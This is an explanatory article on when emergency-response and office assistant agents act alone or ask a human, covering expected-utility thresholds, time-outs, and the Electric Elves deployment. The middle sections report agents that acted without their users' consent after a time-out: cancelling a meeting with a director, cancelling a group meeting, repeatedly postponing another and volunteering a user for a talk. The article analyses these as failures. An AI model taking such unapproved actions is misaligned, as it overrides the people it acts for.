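# Emergency-response assistant agents: when software should act alone, when it should ask, and how the choice has gone wrong

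## The choice between acting and asking

An emergency-response assistant agent is software that helps a person or a crew in an emergency such as a fall at home, a building fire or a flood. It may phone for help, send a team to an address or change a plan. Its designers have to settle beforehand which decisions it makes alone, which it refers to a human, and how long it waits for a reply. Researchers in robotics, spaceflight and office software worked on this problem through the 1990s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

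Suppose a woman lives alone, and the motion sensor in her phone registers what looks like a fall. The phone then lies still for twenty seconds. She may be unconscious on the kitchen floor, or she may have thrown the phone onto the sofa. The phone's assistant can call an ambulance, sound a tone and ask whether she is all right, or do nothing.

Calling for help immediately gets a crew to the user as early as possible if she needs one. If she doesn't, the call ties up a crew that somebody else may be waiting for, and after a few such calls she will probably switch the function off. Asking her first does little harm if she is well. If she is hurt but awake, it delays help by the seconds she takes to reply, and if she is unconscious, by however long the software waits for an answer. Doing nothing is harmless if she is well, but she may die if she needs help.

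### Agents, users and transfers of control

An *agent* is software that chooses and carries out actions on behalf of a person or a team. The *user* is the person the agent acts for and can ask, such as the woman with the phone. At a fire or a disaster, the user may be the *incident commander*, the officer who directs all crews. A *transfer of control* happens when an agent hands a particular decision to someone else, usually its user, or takes that decision back. A *time-out* is the limit on how long the agent waits for an answer. What the agent does after a time-out is a separate and important choice.

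Under *adjustable autonomy*, the right to make a decision can move between agent and human during the work. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998), in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, defined it for NASA's purposes as a system's ability to change its level of autonomy while it operates, whether a human, another system or the system itself makes the change. Operators of many machines at the time had to choose between automatic and manual control. In the paper, "level" covers how complex a command the machine can carry out ("go straight 10 meters" versus "find evidence of stratification in a rock"), how many of its own parts it controls, how long it runs unattended, and when it may override a human.

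*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) treats each decision separately, which suits an ambulance call better than a coarser approach. The agent can make the decision itself or pass it to a person or another program. Ideally the decision goes to whoever will make it best, and that is often the human. But interruptions disrupt people's work, and the human may be unable to reply. When a team depends on the outcome, waiting for a decision also keeps everyone else from doing their part.

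### What makes emergencies hard

The most obvious difficulty is that there may not be time to ask. Dorais and colleagues describe a simulated spacecraft that has to brake into orbit around Saturn. Its main engine overheats as the burn begins, and the control software shuts the engine down to prevent damage, which leaves the craft in danger of flying past the planet. Earth is too far away for a command to arrive in time. The software starts a backup engine it had already prepared, makes a new plan, and carries it out as soon as the spacecraft has cooled. The simulation is evidence that such software can handle a rehearsed kind of trouble and little more, but it is a clear example of a decision the agent cannot usefully pass to anyone. In the kitchen, the radio link is fast and the delay comes from the person, but the lost minutes matter just as much.

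Some users cannot answer because they are unconscious, under rubble, out of radio range, or busy with both hands. The agent often cannot tell which of these is true, and it may not know whether its question arrived. Scerri and colleagues give the example of email, where the software sends a question and cannot tell whether anyone has read it.

The commander and the agent also know different things. An incident commander sees the whole scene and its priorities, but not the position of each crew. An agent that receives position data from one crew's vehicle knows where that crew is, but not what is happening elsewhere. The commander is therefore the better judge of which of two fires matters more, but asking the commander whether this crew can reach the eastern fire in four minutes may produce a later and worse answer than the agent's own. *Human-Agent-Robot Teamwork* (Bradshaw, Dignum and colleagues,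 2012) lists disaster management among the complex, uncertain and fast-moving events that software agents help people to follow. In such events, what either party knows quickly goes out of date, and the right person to ask may change within minutes. A fixed list of "decisions for the human" and "decisions for the machine" will therefore be wrong some of the time.

### Scales of automation

The subject nevertheless began with fixed lists. Bradshaw and colleagues trace it to the psychologist Paul Fitts and his 1951 table of what humans and machines are each better at. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a scale of automation in the 1970s, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens later developed. Their version has ten levels, from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it acts on its own and ignores the human. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration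 in a Shared Workspace Setting* (2024) cuts the ten levels to four, on the ground that people would struggle to keep updating their understanding of the software with so many. In its experiment, 50 participants sorted documents and books with a simulated robot in a computer game about office deliveries. Teams did best when the robot changed its level with the situation, but the human partner was always at the keyboard.

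A scale of autonomy describes how much a machine does alone, but not when the machine should move up or down the scale. The assistant on the phone has to work that out. Bradshaw and colleagues also object to levels of autonomy on broader grounds.

### Rules that decide once

By about 2000, researchers had proposed several rules for when an agent should act and when it should ask. Scerri and colleagues call these rules one-shot because the agent decides once whether to act or to hand over control and wait, and then does not reconsider. This rigidity caused failures when a research group used such an agent day to day. The rules differ in what prompts the agent to ask.

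The simplest rule, which Scerri and colleagues credit to a 1996 paper by Ferguson, Allen and Miller, is that the agent asks when it is unable to make the decision itself. Dorais and colleagues describe a case where this works well, from a NASA test in which four people lived in a sealed chamber for 91 days. For 73 of those days, control software ran the transfer of gases between the crew, a chamber of growing plants and an incinerator. When the software needed a laboratory result that no sensor in the system could supply, it asked the engineers. The choice to ask was easy because the engineers had the result and the software did not. The woman with the phone is a harder case, because the assistant can dial but cannot examine her. Depending on which of these the designer counts as the ability to decide, the agent will never ask or always ask. The rule also doesn't account for the possibility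 that the human is no better informed than the agent.

Uncertainty can also be the trigger for asking. Scerri and colleagues attribute to Gunderson and Martin the rule that an agent gives up control whenever its uncertainty is high. The original work seems to have been more about measuring the effects of uncertainty than about asking. Hexmoor and Desiano (1999), in *Autonomy control software*, a workshop report, write that Gunderson and Martin assigned a probability to each of sensor uncertainty, outside events and operator uncertainty, and found in simulation that each had its own direct effect on whether an agent could carry out its plan. Gunderson and Martin (2000) pursued the same theme in *The effects of uncertainty on plan success in a simulated maintenance robot domain*. As a rule for asking, uncertainty leaves out the stakes. Suppose the assistant puts the chance of a real fall at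 5 per cent. It is 95 per cent sure that all is well, so the rule gives it no reason to ask. Most people would still want it to ask, because someone could be lying unconscious, but they would not want a question about a lunch order at the same odds.

Another rule is to ask whenever an error could do serious harm. Scerri and colleagues attribute this rule to Dorais and colleagues, but that is their interpretation of a paper with a wider subject. In that paper's Saturn simulation, the software acts without asking even though an error could lose the mission. People do seem to like the rule. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace Setting* cites interviews by Hauptman and colleagues about responses to cyberattacks, in which people preferred more autonomy for the software when risks were low and more control for themselves when stakes were high.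 In an emergency, however, a wrong decision and a missed one can both do serious harm, so an agent following this rule would always ask, even when the harm comes from waiting for an answer.

The human can also be the one who errs. Dorais and colleagues wanted their Mars rover to stop an operator from accidentally draining its batteries or tipping it over. Designers who send every dangerous decision to a human are assuming that the danger comes from the machine.

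### The expected-utility rule

An agent can account for both uncertainty and stakes by choosing the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applies this rule to LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype that read the email on a user's screen and offered to open the calendar or enter an appointment. A text classifier, which Horvitz's team first trained on about 1,000 messages (half of them relevant to the calendar), estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut then acted, asked, or did nothing, depending on which had the highest expected utility.

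The same calculation works for the ambulance. Let *p* be the chance that the woman needs help. The values below are invented for illustration. Multiplying them all by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, would not change the result.

| Option | She needs help | She does not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the ambulance | 100 | −40 | 140*p* − 40 |
| Ask her first | 85 | −5 | 90*p* − 5 |
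| Do nothing | −100 | 0 | −100*p* |

Asking scores 85 rather than 100 when she needs help, because the question takes time. It scores −5 when she does not, because the question is a nuisance. The last column is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability. For the call, this is 100*p* − 40(1 − *p*), or 140*p* − 40.

Each expected value is a straight line in *p*, and the agent should choose the action whose line is highest. Calling and asking are equally good where 140*p* − 40 = 90*p* − 5, which gives *p* = 0.70. Asking and doing nothing are equally good where 90*p* − 5 = −100*p*, which gives *p* = 5/190, or about 0.026. So the agent calls above 0.70, asks between 0.026 and 0.70, and does nothing below 0.026. At *p* = 0.5, for instance, asking is worth 40, calling 30 and doing nothing −50. The 5 per cent case that the uncertainty rule missed falls inside the range for asking.

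That range is very wide because asking a question here risks little and protects against a much larger loss. Without the option to ask, the agent would compare only calling with doing nothing. Those two lines cross at *p* = 1/6, so the agent would send an ambulance on a 20 per cent suspicion.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the agent needs a higher probability before it acts, and that inaction does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so a lower probability is enough. In the ambulance example, suppose the agent suspects a cardiac arrest, and the delay from asking lowers the value of asking from 85 to 60 if she needs help. The agent should then call if the probability that she needs help is about 0.47 or higher. If instead ambulances are scarce tonight and the penalty for a needless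 call rises from 40 to 100, the threshold rises to about 0.86.

LookOut also had an option between acting and asking. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and let the user do the rest. Similarly, an emergency assistant might alert a neighbour before calling an ambulance. Each such option adds a line to the graph, but the rule for choosing stays the same.

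People often object that this rule requires someone to put a number on a needless ambulance call, and on a death. LookOut let its users set these values themselves, or skip them and set the two thresholds directly. But as Horvitz points out, a threshold chosen by feel still implies values, and these can be surprising. Suppose a cautious designer decides that the assistant may call only when it is 90 per cent sure, and must otherwise ask. If every other figure in the table stays the same, a threshold of 0.90 makes sense only if a needless call is valued at −140. An injured woman whom nobody helps is valued at −100, so the designer has in effect judged a wasted ambulance trip to be worse, which I doubt many designers would accept if they saw it.

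### The missing answer

The most doubtful number in the table is the 85 for asking a woman who needs help, because it assumes that she replies soon and truthfully. Scerri and colleagues observe that earlier work on adjustable autonomy commonly assumed that the person asked would answer promptly, and they name LookOut as an example.

To relax the assumption, suppose that a woman who needs help answers with probability *r*, and that if she stays silent the agent keeps waiting, which ends as badly as doing nothing. Asking her is then worth 85*r* − 100(1 − *r*) when she needs help. With *r* = 0.5 this is −7.5, and the threshold for calling straight away falls from 0.70 to about 0.25. With *r* = 0, because she is unconscious, asking is worse than doing nothing at any *p* below 1, because it has the same result if she needs help and adds a nuisance if she does not.

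At *p* = 0.6, the agent asks under the original rule, with an expected value of 49. But if an injured woman cannot reply, the expected value of asking is actually −62, compared with 44 for calling immediately. For asking to be better than calling, the agent would have to be about 95 per cent sure that an injured woman would answer. It is unlikely to be that sure, because a fall can knock a person unconscious.

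LookOut did have a time-out. It asked its question, waited for a period that depended on its estimate of how likely the user was to want the service, then made an apologetic gesture and vanished from the screen. But its calculation gave no weight to silence, and it could only withdraw after the time-out. That suits a calendar assistant, since a user who does not reply is most likely busy. When the user is on the kitchen floor, silence is evidence that she needs help. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of *p* = 0.3 that she needs help, and that within half a minute nine in ten healthy users would answer but only two in ten injured ones. If the half-minute passes without a reply, the probability rises to about 0.77. That is above the threshold for calling, but an assistant that behaved like LookOut would withdraw at that point.

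## Office assistants in daily use, 2000

LookOut withdrew when its user did not answer. In 2000 a research group at the University of Southern California tried the opposite rule on its own members. Its project, Electric Elves, gave each person in the group a software agent that handled meetings and other office chores, and the agent made the decision itself if the person had not answered within five minutes. A mistake meant a wasted hour or an awkward apology. The agents ran day and night from June to December.

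In 2000 the agents rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch, but the project matters for emergencies because its researchers later applied the method to simulated fire response. They had a similar use in mind from the start. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes a disaster-response organisation in which every person has such an agent. After an earthquake, the agents would volunteer people and equipment for a team, check that the team had what it needed, arrange transport and monitor the mission.

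### One agent for each member of the group

According to its web page, the Information Sciences Institute's Electric Elves system had been running around the clock since June 1, 2000, with funding from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The developers called each user's agent Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Scerri and colleagues count ten users, with five to ten Fridays usually running at once. Other programs tracked flights, scheduled meetings and found people with suitable skills or interests.

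Friday estimated its user's location from the calendar, infrared signals inside the building, activity on the user's computer and, outdoors, a GPS receiver attached to a Palm VII, a handheld computer with a radio link. It could ask the user questions on the workstation screen, the Palm or a mobile phone. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting in time, Friday could postpone the meeting, cancel it, announce that the user was not coming, or ask the user what to do. It passed the result to the other Fridays, which informed their users. It could also propose its user as the speaker for a research talk, and it ordered meals from nearby restaurants by fax.

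The user nearly always had better information than Friday about whether he would make it to a meeting. But a user who was running late often could not easily reply to Friday, and his colleagues were meanwhile waiting in the meeting room.

### Two decision trees and a time-out

The developers based their first design on CAP, an earlier program that had learned how its users preferred to schedule meetings. Friday learned with C4.5, a standard program that builds a decision tree from examples. A decision tree is a series of tests that ends in a choice. A simple tree might test whether the user is in the building, then whether the meeting starts within ten minutes, and end in "postpone by fifteen minutes".

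Whenever a decision came up during training, Friday recorded the values of a dozen attributes of the situation and asked the user which action he preferred. It also asked whether he wanted Friday to make decisions like this one alone in future. C4.5 built an action tree from the preferred actions and a permission tree from the answers about future decisions. In operation, Friday used the permission tree to determine whether to act or ask. It then either carried out the action tree's choice or sent the user a question and waited.

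At first, Friday waited indefinitely for its user to reply. Early tests went well, but problems soon appeared when a group used it. People arrived for a meeting and waited for news of a missing colleague, while his Friday waited for him to reply. He didn't, and everyone wasted time. The developers therefore set a five-minute time-out, after which Friday followed its action tree.

This improved matters, but it also defeated the purpose of the permission tree, which was to identify the decisions that a user did not want to leave to Friday. If the user did not answer within five minutes, perhaps because he was away from a screen, Friday made those decisions anyway, using the rules he had been unwilling to rely on.

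The five minutes also bore no relation to the decision at hand. A roomful of people could sit idle for that long if Friday asked about a meeting that was about to begin. But five minutes was far too short when it asked whether the user would give a talk, since bidding for a talk could stay open for days.

### Four failures

With the time-out in place, the group put the system into continuous use. Scerri and colleagues give four examples of the failures that followed. These examples cannot be used to calculate an error rate, but they are informative because the developers could identify the cause of each.

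Milind Tambe was one of the developers, and his Friday wrongly cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. C4.5 had generalised too far from the training examples. A tree trained mostly on routine meetings is unlikely to treat a meeting with a director differently, and the developers' main criticism was that Friday ignored how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that Friday calculates a 90 per cent chance that its user wants a meeting cancelled, and that a correct cancellation is worth 10. If the meeting is coffee with a colleague and a wrong cancellation is worth −20, cancelling has an expected value of 7. If the meeting is with the director and a wrong cancellation is worth −500, the expected value is −41. A tree that only predicts the user's most likely preference would cancel both meetings.

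David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting. The immediate cause was the time-out. Pynadath had not replied within the limit, so Friday had to choose an action although it was poorly placed to do so. Scerri and colleagues point out that it could have postponed the meeting to give him longer to respond. A 15-minute delay would have been a small nuisance, and easy to correct if he then turned up.

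Another Friday agent postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned. Presumably the rule covered a user who was absent when a meeting was due to start, and the same conditions held again five minutes later. Each postponement seemed minor on its own. The rule did not account for the annoyance to the other participants, and Friday did not plan far enough ahead to find that one long postponement would be better than dozens of short ones.

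Tambe's Friday also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Chalupsky and colleagues describe what appears to be the same incident. Friday asked him first, but he did not answer within the time limit, so it followed a faulty rule that C4.5 had learned from a handful of examples. A sound rule would have prevented the mistake, and a longer wait might have let him refuse.

The training method has another weakness, which matters more outside an office. Friday learned what its user wanted by asking him, so its examples came from occasions when he was able to answer. If the woman with the phone had an agent of this design, it would ask her after every suspected fall. If she replied for a year that she had dropped the phone and needed nothing, the action tree would learn to do nothing. If she then fell and lost consciousness, the agent would ask, wait five minutes, and do nothing,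 because none of its training examples included a case where she didn't answer.

Scerri and colleagues concede that C4.5 might in theory have learned to balance all these costs and special cases with a very large amount of training data. Collecting that much data in an office would mean many more cancelled meetings. For serious emergencies, there is hardly any data to collect, because any one user has very few emergencies.

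### What the planner improved

The developers replaced the trees with a planner that used a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choices made one after another under uncertainty. The planner weighed the harm of a wrong decision against the harm of keeping colleagues waiting and the chance that the user would still reply. Friday could now revise its choice of who should decide, and it could move a meeting just to gain time.

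Chalupsky and colleagues give an example of how Friday behaves with the planner. If the user has not arrived by 9:55 for a ten o'clock meeting, Friday asks him what to do. If he is still missing at ten, Friday keeps waiting, and at 10:05 it postpones the meeting by fifteen minutes without his approval. By then he has had ten minutes to answer, twice as long as under the old limit, and his colleagues have waited for five. The old design would have timed out at ten o'clock and followed the action tree, which might have called for cancelling the meeting. Postponing is a milder step, and it leaves open whether the user will come.

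The same reasoning dealt with the earlier failures. A single longer postponement scored better than a string of short ones. A wrongful cancellation carried such a heavy penalty that Friday consulted its user before cancelling anything important. When its own judgement was poor, it could postpone the meeting to give the user or itself time to find out more. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four mistakes recurred after the change, and that the remaining errors were typically as minor as asking the user a few minutes sooner than necessary. Users could also forbid particular actions outright.

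Several people began using Electric Elves daily only after the planner had replaced the decision trees. Most of the experience with the system therefore comes from the second design, and the timing suggests that users had little trust in the first.

### Meetings and talks in numbers

Two accounts of the deployment give figures, and they do not match.

| | Scerri and colleagues | Chalupsky and colleagues |
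|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 | 9 |
| Meetings monitored | nearly 700 | 1,128 |
| Meetings postponed or rescheduled | about half, for most users | 285 |
| Share of these done by the agent alone | usually half or more, by user | 230 of 285 (81 per cent) |
| Talks assigned automatically | 5 of 7 | 6 of 8 |

The totals may differ because the counts ended on different dates or treated meetings with several participants differently. Scerri and colleagues include regular meetings that were not held because somebody was travelling, which partly explains why their share of postponed meetings is much higher than the 25 per cent implied by the other count. They also count a meeting once, however often it was moved. Some users had fewer than 20 meetings in the seven months and others had more than 250, so the habits of a few busy people strongly affect any total.

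The two accounts agree on the main point. The agents made at least half of the postponements without a human decision, and people still stepped in often enough to need a way of doing so. Neither figure shows how many of the agents' postponements were right. Agents could act alone often because they judge well, because users seldom answer, or because they are too quick to assume that people are late. The totals also combine postponements that followed an unanswered question with those that Friday made without asking.

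The group held an auction to choose a speaker for each research talk. Each user's Friday assistant could submit a bid indicating whether the user was capable of giving the talk and whether he was willing. A separate program then decided when to stop waiting for bids and whom to appoint, unless the human team leader chose first. The developers wanted the leader to be able to step in because individually reasonable bids could give the same person the job week after week.

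Chalupsky and colleagues list eight auctions. The software chose the speaker in six, and people chose in the other two, on July 6 and September 19, because of special circumstances such as a visitor. Scerri and colleagues list seven auctions, omitting the last one, on November 21. They date all seven to 2001, but elsewhere the same paper dates three of them to 2000, which must be correct because the deployment period ended in December 2000. They also place two auctions on August 3, while the other list has one on August 3 and one on August 31. The repeated date looks like an error, since the meeting was weekly.

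The software did not wait for everyone to bid. It announced the winner of one auction after only four of the group's nine members had bid. On July 27 it appointed a speaker whose bid was "willing" but not "capable". Both papers cite that appointment as a sign of flexibility. This is a generous reading, since the results record who made the choice but not how the talks went. Still, an auction suited this kind of agent well, because there were days to wait, the leader could intervene, and a poor choice risked only a poor talk.

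### Faults that remained

Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008), in *Electric Elves*, drew lessons from the deployment about adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms in offices. The planner had ended the spectacular mistakes, and the remaining problems had more to do with what Friday could observe and how people behaved around it.

Friday could wrongly infer that a user was away when he was in his office reading. It used computer activity as one clue to where people were, and someone reading a printed paper leaves the keyboard idle. Better planning does not fix this, because an agent that starts from the wrong inference can weigh consequences and probabilities correctly and still postpone a meeting the user was about to walk into. The phone on the kitchen floor poses the same problem. An agent can reduce the problem by asking, but the reader might not be looking at the screen, and his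 failure to answer would seem to confirm that he was away.

Friday also changed its behaviour without warning as it learned. The planner updated some of its estimates from experience, including the chance that its user would arrive on time. A small shift in such an estimate can completely change the best action. In the ambulance example, the agent asks when the probability that the woman needs help is 0.69 and calls when it is 0.71. The user doesn't see these numbers, only that an agent which consulted him last week has now acted alone in what looks like the same situation. The new behaviour may be better on average and still do harm, because people plan around what they expect the software to do, and a user who relies on being asked will not think to check.

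The developers reported with good humour that some users began arriving a minute or two early for meetings, in case their agent classed them as late and moved the meeting. The agent was meant to save people effort, but these users were making an effort to prevent it from acting. The equivalent in an emergency would be a firefighter who stops work to send a position report because the software will otherwise treat him as lost.

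Others used the agent as cover for refusing duties. A colleague who declines in person to give a talk is expected to explain, but a Friday's bid of "unwilling" comes with no explanation, and the team leader cannot easily tell whether the user decided, the agent guessed, or the user got the agent to guess that way. An auction depends on honest bids, as would the disaster-response scheme in which agents volunteer people for rescue teams. In that scheme, a false "unavailable" could leave a team short of a medic.

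Users most directly noticed a loss of privacy, because each user's Friday agent tracked their location and posted it on a web page. The page was still popular, since it saved people from hunting for one another. Some users also worried about the credit card numbers that the agents used to pay for lunch. Turning off tracking would have made the agents less useful, because they needed the location data to judge whether their users would be late.

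### Who judged the result

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe designed the system they evaluated, and all three used it. They judged it favourably. Group members exchanged very few emails about late arrivals, the agents took over recruiting speakers, and people let Friday order their lunch so regularly that the owner of a local sandwich shop joked about advertising to computers. They write that most users felt comfortable with their agents.

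The developers had no control group and compared the planner with their memory of what came before it. They did not run half of the office without agents, or test the planner and the decision trees side by side on similar meetings. In the meantime, users had learned how the agents behaved, the developers had corrected other faults in the software, and some people had changed their habits, as the early arrivals did. Any of these could account for part of the improvement. The claim that people spent less time waiting for late colleagues is plausible, but nobody measured waiting time in the months before the agents arrived, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

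The developers were also users, so they understood the agents far better than an ordinary office worker would and had reason to be patient with them. But they were also well placed to recognise faults, and they published failures in which their own agents had embarrassed them in front of colleagues and a director. Their account of what went wrong therefore deserves more confidence than their account of what went right. It describes particular events with identifiable causes, whereas the claims of success rest largely on impressions.

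Even the absence of catastrophes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If the planner made no serious mistake in 700 meetings, and the meetings were independent of one another, the true rate could still have been as high as one serious mistake in about 230 meetings, since at that rate there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. That rate would be excellent for an office but could be far too high for an agent that decides whether to send an ambulance, and seven months with ten users cannot rule it out.

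### The Travel Elves at DARPA

The project also produced agents for travellers, the Travel Elves, which monitored trips using information from the web. People outside the research group eventually used them at DARPA, the agency that had funded Electric Elves. This was a harder test than the office had been, because these travellers had not built the software. Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues (2008) concede in *Beyond the elves* that things at DARPA did not go "exactly as planned", and they trace some of their later research to the experience.

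The developers had documented a weakness in this family of agents years earlier, although it is not an established cause of the trouble at DARPA. The agents took facts such as flight times and restaurant addresses from web pages that other people maintained. They did this through wrappers, small programs that let an agent query a web page as if it were a database. Knoblock, Lerman and colleagues (2003) report in *Agents for Plan Monitoring and Repair* that these pages often changed in ways that broke the wrappers.

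In one example, a wrapper extracts a restaurant's address by finding the word "Address" and taking the next italic text. This works as long as addresses are in italics. If a page prints the address in bold, the wrapper skips to the next italic text, which is the telephone number, and returns that instead. The program reports no error, and the agent treats the telephone number as an address.

This kind of mistake happens before the software chooses whether to act or ask. A planner may weigh every consequence correctly and still postpone the wrong meeting because it has the wrong arrival time for a visitor's flight. It is also unlikely to ask, because nothing in its calculation marks the time as doubtful. Much the same could happen to an emergency agent that reads road closures or hospital capacity from an outside website.

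The remedy was a program that learned the usual pattern of each kind of data and compared new data with it. Street addresses, for instance, tend to begin with a number followed by a capitalised word. When the match became much worse, the program searched the altered page for items that still fitted the pattern and used them to learn a new wrapper. This method can catch a telephone number where an address should be, but not a wrong flight time in the usual format.

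## Planning for a user who may not answer, 2001 to 2002

The planner that replaced Friday's decision trees used a mathematical model of asking and waiting. Its developers presented parts of the model at conferences in 2001 and published the full account in September 2002, in the same article that describes the cancelled meetings and the fifty postponements. An agent using the model plans what to do if nobody replies, whereas under the older rules it chose only once between acting and asking.

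### Strategies instead of single choices

Scerri and colleagues call such a plan a *transfer-of-control strategy*. The agent plans a sequence of steps in advance and follows it until someone makes the decision. Each step either transfers control or makes a *coordination change*, which gains time by changing existing arrangements, such as postponing a meeting.

The paper writes strategies as strings of letters. A means that the agent decides, H that it asks the human user and waits, and D that it makes a coordination change. A number in brackets is a time-out in minutes, so H(5)A means that the agent gives the user five minutes to answer and then decides itself. Friday followed plain H at first, and H(5)A once it had a time-out. The letter e stands for any "entity" that could make the decision, whether a person or another program. In eDeA, the agent asks an entity, makes a coordination change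 to gain time, asks again, and finally decides itself. If the user is the only one it can ask, eDeA is the same as HDHA.

A strategy can also begin with the agent. In ADAH, an example from Scerri and colleagues, an agent tries to make a decision, but its computer is busy with more urgent work. The agent tells the other agents that the joint activity will start late, tries again, and turns to the user only if it still has no answer.

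The number of possible strategies grows quickly. With ten people and programs to choose from and four steps, there are about 10,000 orders in which to ask them, not counting the choice of time-outs.

### The four quantities

To compare strategies, the agent needs a measure of how good each decision-maker is. *Decision quality* is the expected value of a decision by a given person or agent, including the harm from mistakes. It can change over time. For example, a user may not know at 9:30 whether he will be late for a 10:00 meeting, but he almost certainly knows by 9:58.

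The agent also needs the *response probability*, the chance that a person will have answered by a given time. In the Electric Elves office, that probability depended mostly on where the question appeared. Users took five minutes on average to answer a box on their workstation screen and an hour to answer a message on the Palm handheld. When Friday asked whether they would give a research talk, they took about two days.

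The *wait cost*, *W*(*t*), is what the team loses if the decision has not been made by time *t*. It never falls, and it stops rising at a deadline, after which further delay does no more harm. Each decision has its own curve. For example, a full audience waiting for its speaker loses more per minute than two colleagues waiting for a third.

A coordination change inconveniences everyone else, but it returns the wait cost to its level some minutes earlier. If Friday postpones a ten o'clock meeting by 15 minutes, the wait cost resumes from the low level it had at 9:45.

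The utility of a decision is its quality minus the wait cost at the moment somebody makes it. Since nobody knows when the user will reply, the agent averages over the possible reply times. Let $Q_H$ and $Q_A$ be the decision quality of the user and the agent, which are constant here for simplicity. Let $p(t)$ be the probability density of a reply at time $t$, and $S(t)$ the chance that no reply has come by then. Acting at once, asking forever, and asking until time $T$ before acting have these expected utilities:

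$$EU(A) = Q_A - W(0)$$

$$EU(H) = \int_0^{\infty} p(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt$$

$$EU(H(T)A) = \int_0^{T} p(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + S(T)\,[Q_A - W(T)]$$

In the last formula, the integral covers the cases where the user replies in time, and the final term covers the case where the agent has to take over.

Now suppose the agent makes a coordination change at time $\Delta$, at a price of $D_{cost}$, and sets the clock back by $D_{value}$. By a later time $t$ the total cost is

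$$C(t) = W(\Delta) + D_{cost} + W(t - D_{value}) - W(\Delta - D_{value})$$

This is the wait cost up to the change, plus the price of the change, plus whatever has built up since then from the earlier point on the curve. The strategy HDHA is then worth

$$\int_0^{\Delta} p(t)\,[Q_H - W(t)]\,dt + \int_{\Delta}^{T} p(t)\,[Q_H - C(t)]\,dt + S(T)\,[Q_A - C(T)]$$

The paper's running text gives the last two wait-cost terms the opposite signs from those used here. The signs in the text cannot be right, because they would make a decision more valuable the longer it was delayed. The signs used here match the paper's table of formulas.

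### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's 4. The user's reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five minutes, so the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long the user has been silent. Waiting *t* minutes lowers the value of either decision by 0.1*t*². A five-minute wait therefore lowers it by 2.5, and after ten minutes even the user's decision is worth nothing.

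Acting at once gives 4. If the agent asks and waits as long as it takes for an answer, it always gets the decision worth 10, but the average penalty for waiting is 0.1 × 2 × 5² = 5, which leaves 5. Asking is only slightly better than acting here because the few occasions when the user takes a quarter of an hour raise the average penalty.

Suppose the agent instead asks the user, waits up to six minutes for a reply, and acts alone if none comes. The user has a 70 per cent chance of replying in that time, and the average decision quality is 8.193. The average penalty for waiting is only 1.687, since no wait lasts longer than six minutes. Subtracting the penalty from the quality gives the strategy a value of 6.51, clearly more than acting at once or waiting forever.

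The agent can do better still by postponing. If the user has not replied by minute six, the agent sets the clock back six minutes, at a penalty of 1, and keeps asking for another six minutes. It acts only if he still has not replied. This plan has a value of 6.96.

The right-hand column below repeats the calculation for a user whose replies take an hour on average, like those on the Palm.

| Strategy | Mean reply time 5 minutes | Mean reply time 60 minutes |
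|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| H | 5 | −710 |
| H(5)A | 6.47 | 2.11 |
| H(6)A | 6.51 | 1.20 |
| H(6)DH(6)A | 6.96 | −2.23 |

When the user replies quickly, a five-minute time-out is almost as good as the best possible one. It is worse than never asking when replies are slow, because the agent nearly always waits five minutes for nothing and then makes the decision it could have made at the start. Waiting forever has disastrous results. Friday's fixed limit was therefore reasonable while its user was at his desk but poor once he left the building.

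### When to stop waiting

The best time-out follows from a simple comparison. Suppose the user has not replied by time *T* and the agent considers waiting a moment longer. The benefit is the chance that he replies in that moment multiplied by how much better his decision is than the agent's. The price is the extra wait cost. As long as the benefit is larger, the agent should wait, and it should take control back when the two are equal:

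$$W'(T) = \rho\,(Q_H - Q_A)$$

Here $\rho$ is the reply rate (one divided by the mean reply time), and $W'(T)$ is how fast the wait cost is rising. Differentiating the formula for H(T)A and setting the result to zero gives the same rule. In the example, 0.2*T* = 0.2 × 6, so the agent should wait six minutes.

If the mean reply time is an hour, the best time-out falls to half a minute and the strategy is worth 4.02, hardly more than acting immediately. The software should therefore wait less time for a slow user, though many people would probably set it to wait longer.

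The rule gives a longer time-out when the user would make a much better decision than the agent. Suppose the five-minute user's agent must decide whether to cancel a meeting with the director, and is so likely to get it wrong that its decision is worth −50. The rule gives a time-out of an hour, by which point the user has almost certainly replied. This strategy is worth 5, compared with −13.39 for the fixed five-minute time-out. Scerri and colleagues give roughly this explanation for Friday's record with H(5)A, which they find works well when the user and the agent are about equally good at the decision and very badly when the user is ten times better.

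Whether the agent should set a time-out depends on how the harm from delay grows, as well as on its size. Suppose the harm rises by a steady 1 for every minute of waiting. The chance of a reply is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 per minute, so the agent should keep waiting and never take control back. If the harm rises by 1.3 per minute, the agent should never ask. Asking and then taking control back after a time-out makes sense only if each further minute of delay does more harm than the last, or if a reply becomes less likely.

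The paper's first lemma states that a strategy should end with the agent taking control if, at some point before the deadline, the expected loss from leaving the decision with the user exceeds the value of his better judgement. The lemma establishes whether the agent should ever take over, but not when. In the worked example, after one minute of silence, acting is already better than waiting forever. But until minute six, asking a little longer is better than either, so an agent that took over as soon as the lemma's condition held would do so five minutes too early.

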